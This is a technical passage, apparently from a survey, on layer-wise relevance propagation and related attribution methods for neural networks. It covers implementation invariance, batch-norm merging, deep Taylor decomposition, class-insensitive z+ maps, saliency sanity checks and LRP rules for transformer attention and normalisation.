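Networks that multiply activations together need another rule alongside the epsilon rule. A common choice gives each of two factors half of the product's relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule violates implementation invariance for the function x₁·x₂·x₃. At (2, 3, 4) the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, which then gives 6 to each of its factors.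 If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), x₁ receives 12 instead of 6.

| Method | (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | x₁·(x₂·x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, equal split | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| IG, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

Grouping the factors differently doesn't change their product, but it changes how much relevance each factor receives when every multiplication splits relevance in half. The discrepancy grows with the number of factors. In a product of ten factors multiplied one after another, the last receives half of the relevance and the first two receive 1/512 each. Treating the whole product as one operation and splitting relevance equally would give each factor in the example 8, but the program would have to detect that the separate multiplications belong together.

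You et al. also tested the rule on linear attention. A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention, which uses three matrices computed from the input: the queries Q, keys K and values V. Standard attention applies softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V. Linear attention can omit the softmax, which makes (QKᵀ)V equal to Q(KᵀV).

They built one small network for each grouping, with the same weights in both, and trained them on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and flattened into sequences of 196. The accuracy was 85%. They computed attributions with leave-one-out, IG and AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers that includes the equal split. For leave-one-out, they set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The table gives the average correlations between the attribution maps.

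| Method | Between the two groupings | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IG | 1.00 | −0.37 for both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 for one, −0.07 for the other |

The relevance maps from the two groupings have a correlation of 0.79, so the grouping affects the scores of a trained network, though the maps are still fairly similar. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out is close to zero for both groupings, so regrouping can't be the main reason the two methods disagree here.

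IG's correlation of −0.37 is harder to interpret because You et al. scaled every map to sum to one before computing the correlations, and dividing a map by a negative total reverses all its signs. They conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution. Even dividing the output equally among all the inputs would be implementation-invariant.

The experiment does not carry over directly to standard transformers, because the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping. You et al. suggest only that standard attention may have the same problem. For BERT, they instead compare different LRP rules.

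### Merging batch-normalisation layers

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales activations to make training more stable. After training, its constants no longer change, and the layer computes

BN(a) = c·(a − μ)/s + d

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and c and d are learned. Image networks often contain dozens of these layers, and it was unclear how LRP should treat them. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, report that some earlier work bypassed them, passing the relevance through unchanged.

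Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean of 2 from the first and leaves the second unchanged, and the next neuron adds the results to get 1 + 1 = 2. If that neuron's relevance is also 2, passing relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged gives 1 to each activation. A single neuron with a bias of −2 can do the same calculation as 3 + 1 − 2. The epsilon rule then gives 3 and 1 to the activations and −2 to the bias.

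The remedy is to merge each normalisation layer into a neighbouring weighted sum before running LRP. When the layer comes directly after a sum with weights w and bias b, the merged sum has

w′ = (c/s)·w and b′ = (c/s)·(b − μ) + d

A similar formula covers a normalisation layer that comes before the sum. The network's output stays the same, and networks that differ only in whether normalisation is a separate step now have the same form. You and colleagues credit this remedy to Guillemot and colleagues and to a 2021 paper by Yeom and colleagues.

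On CIFAR-10, Guillemot and colleagues found that merging gave heatmaps with clearer contrast between object and background than bypassing did, especially when the background was uneven. On MNIST, the difference was small for a convolutional network. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with either method, and Guillemot and colleagues called them unusable. These are judgements by eye, based on the assumption that a good heatmap marks the pixels a person would choose, but a network may rely on other pixels.

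In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) blurred regions of ImageNet photographs in order of relevance and recorded the average drop in the class score, where a larger drop is better. The table gives their results for two common mixtures of LRP rules, ε+ and α2β1, which treat positive and negative terms differently.

| Network | ε+, separate layers | ε+, merged | α2β1, separate layers | α2β1, merged |
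|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Merging helped DenseNet most and made no difference to ResNet. It made α2β1 considerably worse on EfficientNet, which Pahde and colleagues take as a sign that this mixture does not suit the network. That explanation is not very convincing, because α2β1 did slightly better than ε+ on the same network before merging.

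DenseNet also needed an extra step, because a ReLU separates each normalisation layer from the next weighted sum. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation layer and the ReLU, and replace the ReLU with a function that outputs a threshold value, t, for any input below t. A neuron that used to output zero can therefore output t and receive relevance. The good DenseNet results suggest that this did little harm. Padding the edges of an image with zeros after normalisation causes another problem, because the merged bias then has to vary with position, which a standard convolutional layer does not allow.

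Merging makes the treatment of these layers consistent but does not show which treatment is right. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, the scores of 1 and 1 measure each activation from the mean the layer subtracted, while the scores of 3 and 1 measure each activation from zero. Choosing between these scores means choosing a baseline, as it did for a linear model with a bias.

The remedy does not work for layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, either. Layer normalisation computes its mean and scale from the current input, so fixed weights cannot absorb it. You et al. propose treating larger blocks of attention as single units, by analogy with merging, but leave developing such a method to future work.

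### Explaining the function or the computation

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that does not include how the network is built. They add that training may reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights, and that this should not change the attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that a method without implementation invariance may describe unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

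On the other hand, someone may want to know how this particular network computes its output. Pahde and colleagues point out that methods like LRP pass messages through the network, so its structure affects them by design. Scores for internal neurons have to depend on that structure to some extent. Removing the first hidden neuron from the tanh network lowers the output by 0.459, but removing its counterpart from the sigmoid version lowers it by 1.382, because the bias of −2 remains. A method that gave these two neurons equal scores would be wrong about at least one.

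This defence is much weaker for the inputs. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.459 in both versions, and any other change to x₁ has the same effect in both, yet LRP gives x₁ about twice the score in the sigmoid version. The defence is weakest for a regrouped product, because a programmer may choose the grouping only to save time. In the MNIST networks, with 196 pixels and 32 numbers per pixel, Q(KᵀV) needs about a sixth as many multiplications as (QKᵀ)V. If a faster program changes the attributions without changing any prediction, the difference is an artefact of the method. People who compare LRP scores across networks should at least put the networks into the same form first and report the form used.

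### The sensitivity axiom

Plain gradients satisfy implementation invariance, but they are not a good attribution method because they violate sensitivity, the other axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues consider fundamental. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score.

Their counterexample is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a one-input version of the saturated network discussed earlier. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. IG gives x a score of 1. It always satisfies the axiom because of completeness. Features that did not change receive zero, so the one that did must receive the whole change in the output.

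Sundararajan and colleagues say that both DeepLIFT and LRP avoid this failure by measuring changes from a baseline. DeepLIFT does give x a score of 1, but the epsilon rule gives it zero, as it did for both inputs of the larger network. On ReLU networks, the epsilon rule, like gradient times input, is implementation-invariant but can violate sensitivity. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues say the reverse about LRP, that it satisfies sensitivity but is not implementation-invariant.

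Biases cause the violation. In a network without biases where f(0) = 0, such as the all-tanh example, the epsilon rule satisfies the axiom for a zero baseline. If only one input is non-zero, only that input can receive relevance, so by conservation it receives the entire output.

The axiom also requires a score of zero for any input that the function does not depend on. Gradients and IG always satisfy this requirement because the derivative with respect to such an input is zero everywhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some LRP rules violate it, and the z⁺ scores for the disconnected regions in VGG19 are an example.

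## Rules that favour positive contributions, and whether they still depend on the class

The epsilon rule matches gradient times input on ReLU networks, so its maps of deep image networks are noisy too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the noise-like gradients of such networks also make gradient times input noisy. In LRP, this happens because positive and negative messages can grow while their sum stays the same. For example, the earlier neuron with terms of 3 and −1 turns a relevance of 2 into messages of 3 and −1, whose sizes add up to 4. If every neuron in ten layers doubled the total size, it could grow a thousandfold, and only cancellation between the messages would keep their sum equal to the output.

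### Four ways to divide the same relevance

Other LRP rules limit this growth by treating positive and negative terms differently. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015 alongside the epsilon rule, divides relevance among the two groups separately:

R(i←j) = (α · z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻/z_j⁻) · R_j, with α ≥ 1 and α − β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ is z_ij if it is positive and zero otherwise, z_ij⁻ is z_ij if it is negative and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their respective sums. The positive terms together receive α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative terms together receive −β times it. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 is called α2β1.

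With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative terms receive nothing. This is the z⁺ rule:

R(i←j) = (z_ij⁺/z_j⁺) · R_j

The gamma rule is a compromise between the z⁺ rule and the epsilon rule. It increases each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance in proportion:

R(i←j) = a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) · R_j

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0, it is the proportional rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule.

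The table applies these rules to the neuron with terms of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2. The last two columns give the sum of the messages' absolute values divided by the neuron's relevance. The last column is for a different neuron, whose terms, 5 and −4.9, nearly cancel.

| Rule | Messages | Total size, terms 3 and −1 | Total size, terms 5 and −4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, negligible ε | 3 and −1 | 2 | 99 |
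| α2β1 | 4 and −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 and −0.73 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 and −0.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| z⁺ | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the rules conserve relevance, so each pair of messages adds up to 2. The total absolute relevance never grows under the z⁺ rule and grows by at most a factor of 3 under α2β1, however closely the terms cancel. But under α2β1, the negative terms together always receive −1 times the relevance, even if they are tiny. If the second term were −0.01 instead of −1 and the relevance were 2.99, the messages would be 5.98 and −2.99.

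These rules are invariant to the activation function in the same limited sense as the epsilon rule, but they no longer equal gradient times input on ReLU networks. For the neuron in the table, gradient times input gives 3 and −1, which only the epsilon rule reproduces. Written as a modified gradient, the z⁺ rule replaces negative weights with zero and multiplies by a_j/z_j⁺, which is 2/3 here, instead of by 1, the slope of an active ReLU neuron. The z⁺ rule and gradient times input agree only if no active neuron has a negative term or a bias.

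### Different rules at different depths

People often combine the rules in a composite scheme. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe two influential proposals in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Montavon and others (2019), in an overview of LRP, recommend a mixture of the proportional, epsilon and gamma rules. Kohlbrenner and others (2020) used the z⁺ rule for the convolutional layers and the proportional rule for the fully connected layers at the top. They found that with this mixture the map changed when they explained a different class, whereas it hardly changed when they used the z⁺ rule in every layer.

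The pixels usually need a rule of their own, because they have a limited range and black may be encoded as zero. If l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, the rule for the first layer replaces each term with

x_i·w_ij − l·w_ij⁺ − h·w_ij⁻

This rule measures each pixel from the end of its range that supports the neuron least. For pixels between 0 and 1, a black pixel with a weight of −2 has a term of 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, because a white pixel there would have lowered the sum by 2. A black ball on a white background can therefore receive relevance, whereas gradient times input always gives black pixels zero because their value is 0.

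Binder and colleagues give a complete example for VGG-16. They use the pixel-range rule in the first layer, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, and the proportional rule in the fully connected layers. In the pooling layers, they divide relevance in proportion to the squared activations.

Sixt and Landgraf object that the reasons for such mixtures are vague. They say the 2019 overview tells users to inspect the layers and ask which explanation people find most understandable. That advice is useful for drawing a picture, but an easily understood explanation can still misdescribe the model.

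### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a more principled reason for some of these rules. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) starts by requiring that a heatmap's scores add up to the output and that none be negative. The second requirement assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class. Many ways of dividing the output satisfy both requirements, as is also true of LRP's own constraints.

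To choose among the possibilities, they expand the output around a root point x̃, an input at which the output is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Each term in the sum is the score of one pixel. In one illustration, the network detects buildings and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the two images differ only in the building's pixels. But finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and may fail, so the method makes a separate expansion for each neuron, where a root point is easy to find.

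Suppose that a ReLU neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant c. While the neuron is active, the derivative of its relevance with respect to input i is c·w_ij. Its message is then

R(i←j) = c·w_ij·(a_i − ã_i)

where ã is a root point of the neuron. The choice of ã determines the rule. Take c = 1, activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and −1, which give the terms 3 and −1 again. The neuron computes a₁ − a₂, so its output reaches zero wherever the two activations are equal.

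| Rule | Root point | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| α2β1 | (−1, −1) | 4 and −2 |
| Proportional | (0, 0) | 3 and −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 and −0.4 |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| w² | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 |

In deep Taylor decomposition, the w² rule is meant for inputs with no limits on their values. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and uses the root point nearest to the present activations. The z⁺ rule is meant for inputs that can't be negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU layer. Its root point always lies between zero and the present activations, so a ReLU layer could produce its values. The root point that reproduces α2β1 here includes −1, which a ReLU neuron can't output.

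### The objection to the root points

The table also shows the weakness of the theory, which allows any division of this neuron's relevance that adds up to 2. Any point (t, t) is a root of the neuron and gives messages of 3 − t and t − 1. With t = 3, all the relevance goes to the second input, which lowers the neuron's output. Montavon and colleagues say that a good root point removes the object and otherwise stays close to the original image. For this neuron, the closest root still gives both inputs a score of 1, although they have opposite effects.

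Sixt and Landgraf extend this objection to whole networks. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its gradient may change from one region to the next. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time does not enlarge these regions.

The result then depends on whether the root points move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, the scores equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, so deep Taylor decomposition is no more stable than the gradient it was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives also enter the formula. The theory hardly restricts these derivatives, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can justify any explanation.

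They also checked whether the usual rules choose valid root points, using a thousand random inputs to a ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, when all should have. In 13.9% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

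The network was tiny and untrained, so we can infer little from these percentages about the size of the error in VGG-16, but they are enough to refute a general guarantee. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more linear regions.

A smooth activation function such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions, but each expansion would add another derivative, so a network with n layers would need derivatives of order n. The z⁺ formula can be computed with any activation function, but its theoretical justification depends on ReLU.

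Montavon and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2015, when they acknowledged that nobody can write down every property a heatmap should have and that the choice of algorithm implicitly determines the properties left unspecified. This is a reasonable defence of using deep Taylor decomposition to generate rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are correct, so they need experimental support.

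### Why the map can stop depending on the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that the z⁺ rule can produce nearly the same map whichever class is being explained. This happens because the rule never assigns an input a negative fraction of the relevance.

The fractions for a layer form a matrix, with one column for each neuron in the layer above showing how that neuron divides its relevance. The backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one such matrix after another. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. At each step, A sends 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while B sends 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows where one unit of relevance goes when it starts at A and when it starts at B.

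| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 3 | 58.3% and 41.7% | 55.6% and 44.4% |
| 5 | 57.2% and 42.8% | 57.0% and 43.0% |

If A and B stand for two classes, their explanations are almost identical after five layers. Each layer mixes the two distributions with non-negative weights, so their differences shrink.

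Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a product of many non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix c·γᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c, so the layers near the output can change only the scale of the map, which people usually remove when they normalise the map for display. Geometrically, the columns of the product lie in a cone that narrows with each further matrix. The proof does not apply to the epsilon rule, which allows negative entries that can take a vector out of the cone.

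Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron takes input from only a small part of the image. A 1×1 convolution can mix channels within each position but not across positions.

### Which rules escape

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 200 images. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, propagated these downwards, and compared the results for different random starts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two results point in the same direction.

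| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Proportional rule | no convergence |
| z⁺ (α1β0) | among the fastest to converge |
| α2β1 | similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α5β4 | weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT | no convergence |

For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. The α2β1 rule also converged, although the theorem does not cover its negative entries. Larger values of α and β can prevent convergence, but the maps then become noisy. The tested version of DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other. Once this interaction was removed, it converged as well.

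They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

Composite schemes only partly prevent convergence. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers use the proportional rule and don't converge, so the map changes with the class, but convergence begins in the convolutional layers below. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the upper layers can brighten or darken the map in an 8 by 8 grid but can't change the details within each cell. On ResNet-50, the composite scheme did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network averages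 over all positions before its only fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of just 7 by 7.

The theorem does not guarantee convergence for the gamma rule, because the rule's fractions can be negative for any finite γ. With large values of γ, however, the rule is nearly the same as the z⁺ rule.

Arras and others disputed the practical importance of this result in 2022. They tested attribution on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the objects relevant to each question are known. The z⁺ rule highlighted these objects particularly well, and they suggested that convergence might matter only for networks with very many layers.

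Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. For the same question, the maps for the right answer and a wrong answer looked the same, but asking a different question changed the map. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the last layers, so the question affects the activations that determine the map even if the final answer does not. Their explanation is convincing, and it means that a map can highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose one answer over another.

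A map that barely depends on the class may be acceptable for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans in Alzheimer's research, where local features are informative and the same image contains little conflicting evidence. Such a map is not acceptable for explaining why a network classified a photograph as "cat" when it also contains a dog. A map that barely depends on the upper layers because of the convergence will also look clean and change little when the input changes slightly, so stability alone is weak evidence in its favour.

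### Testing maps by randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the experiment that prompted much of this work. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned.

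The plain gradient changed substantially, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, did not. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that exaggerated the similarity for the early layers, but confirmed that the method ignores the last layers.

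The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) depended on how the maps were compared. On the image network Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline came from the image, because both methods multiply by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, and that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

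In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On handwritten digits, the gradient-times-input and IG maps still showed the digit, although many attributions had changed sign. Someone looking only at the shape could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

When Sixt and colleagues applied the weight-randomisation test to LRP, the z⁺ maps stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers had been given random weights, whereas the maps from the proportional rule changed.

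### Whether the test favours noisy maps

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, argue that the test can't rank attribution methods. One problem is the similarity measure. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A random number generator that ignored both the image and the network would pass easily. Noisy gradient maps have some of the same advantage.

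They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely, because much of the network's behaviour survives the randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random weights above them can make the lake relevant. Channels with large activations also tend to dominate the sums in the random layers. They prove that if one group of neurons has activations at least ten times those of an equally large group, the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the larger ones in a random positive sum. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When they randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

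They conclude that the test can show whether a map reacts to the weights at all but should not be used to rank methods that pass. The choice of task also affects the result, and they cite *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) as evidence that a method may fail because of the data rather than because it ignores the network.

These criticisms are sound, but they don't refute the case against the z⁺ rule. Comparing the maps for "cat" and "dog" involves no random weights, and the cosine measurements don't use SSIM. The near-identical results also follow from a theorem about the rule. The noise argument does weaken the evidence that gradient maps distinguish classes well, since low similarity between the maps for two classes may partly be noise.

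Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on the 2022 critique, revised the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version adds noise to the input 50 times and averages the maps before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that the original lower layers can't pass their features on. With the averaging, gradient-based methods scored worse, while the z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The narrower gap supports the argument about noise, but most of the gap remained, so noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of it.

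Their efficient version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

(H_random − H_original) / H_original

H is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. It is zero if all the scores fall in one bin and rises as they spread evenly over many bins. Among ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, none was consistently best, and none had maps that became as disordered as a purely random map.

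This version randomises every layer at once, so a map that depends only on the lower layers can still change and get a good score. A good score therefore does not show whether a method depends on the class.

### Subtracting the other classes

Another remedy is to explain what distinguishes one class from the rest. In contrastive LRP, which Gu and others proposed in 2018, the chosen class starts with positive relevance and the other classes with negative relevance. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) describes a version in which the chosen class starts with its logit and each other class starts with an equal share of the negated logit. With three classes and a logit of 4, the starting values are 4, −2 and −2. After the backward pass, the method keeps only the positive scores.

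Iwana and colleagues object to the equal shares, because a class that is absent from the image gets the same penalty as one that is present. They start instead from the derivative of the chosen class's probability p_t with respect to each logit:

p_t·(1 − p_t) for the chosen class, and −p_t·p_n for every other class n

If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values for the most likely class are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The more probable of the other two classes therefore gets the larger negative value. Using these starting values brings a derivative back into LRP, though only that of the softmax.

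On ImageNet photographs, their maps for "zebra" singled out the zebras, while ordinary LRP with the z⁺ rule also marked other animals and much of the background. In a picture labelled "spider web", the method removed most of the spider. It did poorly when the object filled the image or took up only a small part of it. Sixt and colleagues describe Gu's method differently, with the other classes weighted by their logits. The objection to equal penalties would not apply directly to that version.

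In both methods, the scores lose their original meaning. The starting values add up to zero, so by conservation the input scores do too. After the negative scores are discarded, the total of the remaining scores doesn't correspond to any output of the network.

Subtracting the results for two classes does not stop them from converging, as Sixt and colleagues point out. In the example with neurons A and B, the subtraction after five layers leaves about 0.24% for one neuron and −0.24% for the other. The signs are right, and rescaling makes the difference visible. If the convergence were complete, the difference would be zero and rescaling would not help. The subtraction is therefore useful only if the layers have preserved some information about the class, which is more likely if the upper layers use the epsilon rule.

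*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also compares the classes, but only after computing a map for each one. It uses these maps to set irrelevant features in the chosen map to zero. With this change, both LRP and gradient times input passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that the remaining features are the ones the network used.

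## Transformers: softmax, attention products, normalisation and gates

A transformer starts with one embedding vector per token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small neural network that processes each token separately. Each block adds its result to each token's existing vector, and normalisation steps keep the vectors' values in a stable range.

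Attention blocks contain several attention heads, which run side by side. From each token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all by weighted sums. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_i of each token i, which gives the attention scores s_i. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights p_i, which add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

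s_i = q·k_i / √d

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

o = Σ_i p_i·v_i

Here d is the length of the query. A head might use this to bring information about a name to a later pronoun.

The identity rule covers GELU and SiLU in the feed-forward block because each takes one number and returns one number. Softmax, the product p_i·v_i and normalisation each combine several inputs, so the identity rule doesn't cover them, and each needs its own rule for dividing relevance among those inputs. In softmax, raising one score lowers the weights of all the other tokens. In the product, both factors depend on the input. Normalisation divides every entry of a vector by a quantity computed from all of them.

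### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The ε in this formula is part of the network and is unrelated to LRP's stabilizer. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, divides the entries by their root mean square without subtracting the mean.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that gradient times input loses almost everything at layer normalisation:

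Σ R(x_i) = (1 − variance/(variance + ε)) · Σ R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total is left, because doubling every entry of x barely changes y. The gradient-times-input scores add up to exactly the derivative of y in the direction of x, which is therefore close to zero.

To fix this, they hold the standard deviation constant during the backward pass. The layer then becomes a weighted sum, to which the usual proportional rule applies. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) later derived essentially the same treatment from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the root point. It uses the epsilon rule for subtracting the mean and passes relevance unchanged through the division.

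Suppose RMSNorm receives activations of 3 and 4, and the next neuron adds the two outputs. The root mean square is 3.54, so the sum is 0.849 + 1.131 = 1.980.

| Method | Activation of 3 | Activation of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.136 | −0.136 | 0 |
| Root mean square held constant | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.980 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.566 | 0.566 | 1.131 |

Holding the divisor constant restores the total, but removing one activation also makes the divisor smaller, which enlarges the other result. The actual drops are therefore smaller than the rule suggests, and they happen to be equal in this example.

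### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues treat attention in the same way. Their method, known as CP-LRP for "conservative propagation", holds the attention weights constant, so that a head computes only a weighted sum of values. For one entry of the output, the rule is

R(v_i) = (p_i·v_i / o) · R(o)

Queries and keys receive no relevance. These rules take little code to implement because they give the same result as gradient times input with the attention weights and normalisation divisors treated as constants. In PyTorch, calling `detach` on those weights and divisors makes them constants.

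Ali and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient everywhere else, so their original version still multiplies by the derivative of GELU in the feed-forward block, a factor that the identity rule would have removed. Arras and colleagues also note that early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. Two papers that report results for "CP-LRP" may therefore have treated the activation functions differently.

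The main objection to CP-LRP is that attention weights can determine the model's answer. For example, if a text lists the capitals of France and Italy and then asks for the capital of Italy, the word "Italy" in the question may direct an attention head to "Rome" in the list. CP-LRP attributes that head's output to the value it copied from "Rome" and gives "Italy" no credit for directing it there, although "Italy" may still receive relevance through other heads and layers.

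### AttnLRP: relevance for the weights too

AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights. It first divides a head's output among the terms p_i·v_i with the epsilon rule, and then gives half of each term's relevance to the weight and half to the value:

R(p_i) = R(v_i) = (p_i·v_i / 2o) · R(o)

Value vectors usually have many entries, and an attention weight receives relevance from all of them. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, which divides a product equally between its two factors if the baseline is zero for both. Zero is an odd baseline for attention weights because they add up to 1 and so can't all be zero.

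The weights' relevance then goes through softmax to the scores:

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_k R(p_k))

This formula is gradient times input applied to softmax. The derivation expresses the relevance of each weight p_k as p_k times a coefficient, R(p_k)/p_k, as in the earlier proof that LRP equals a modified gradient. The derivative of p_k with respect to s_i is p_i·(1 − p_i) when k = i, and −p_k·p_i otherwise. Multiplying the coefficients by these derivatives, adding the results and multiplying by s_i gives the rule. LRP thus uses the derivative of softmax, although it avoids that of SiLU or GELU. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so each of them receives half of its relevance.

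The total relevance of the scores generally differs from that of the weights. Achtibat and colleagues accept this difference because softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero, and they regard this default as a hidden bias that should absorb part of the relevance. The condition f(0) = 0 in the 2015 paper reflects a similar concern.

Earlier variants of LRP forced relevance to be conserved at softmax, and Achtibat and colleagues report that most of them can become numerically unstable. With two tokens and no hidden bias, the scores s₁ and s₂ receive fractions s₁/(s₁ − s₂) and −s₂/(s₁ − s₂) of the relevance. For scores of 2.1 and 2, these fractions are 21 and −20, and for equal scores they are undefined.

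### One attention head under both sets of rules

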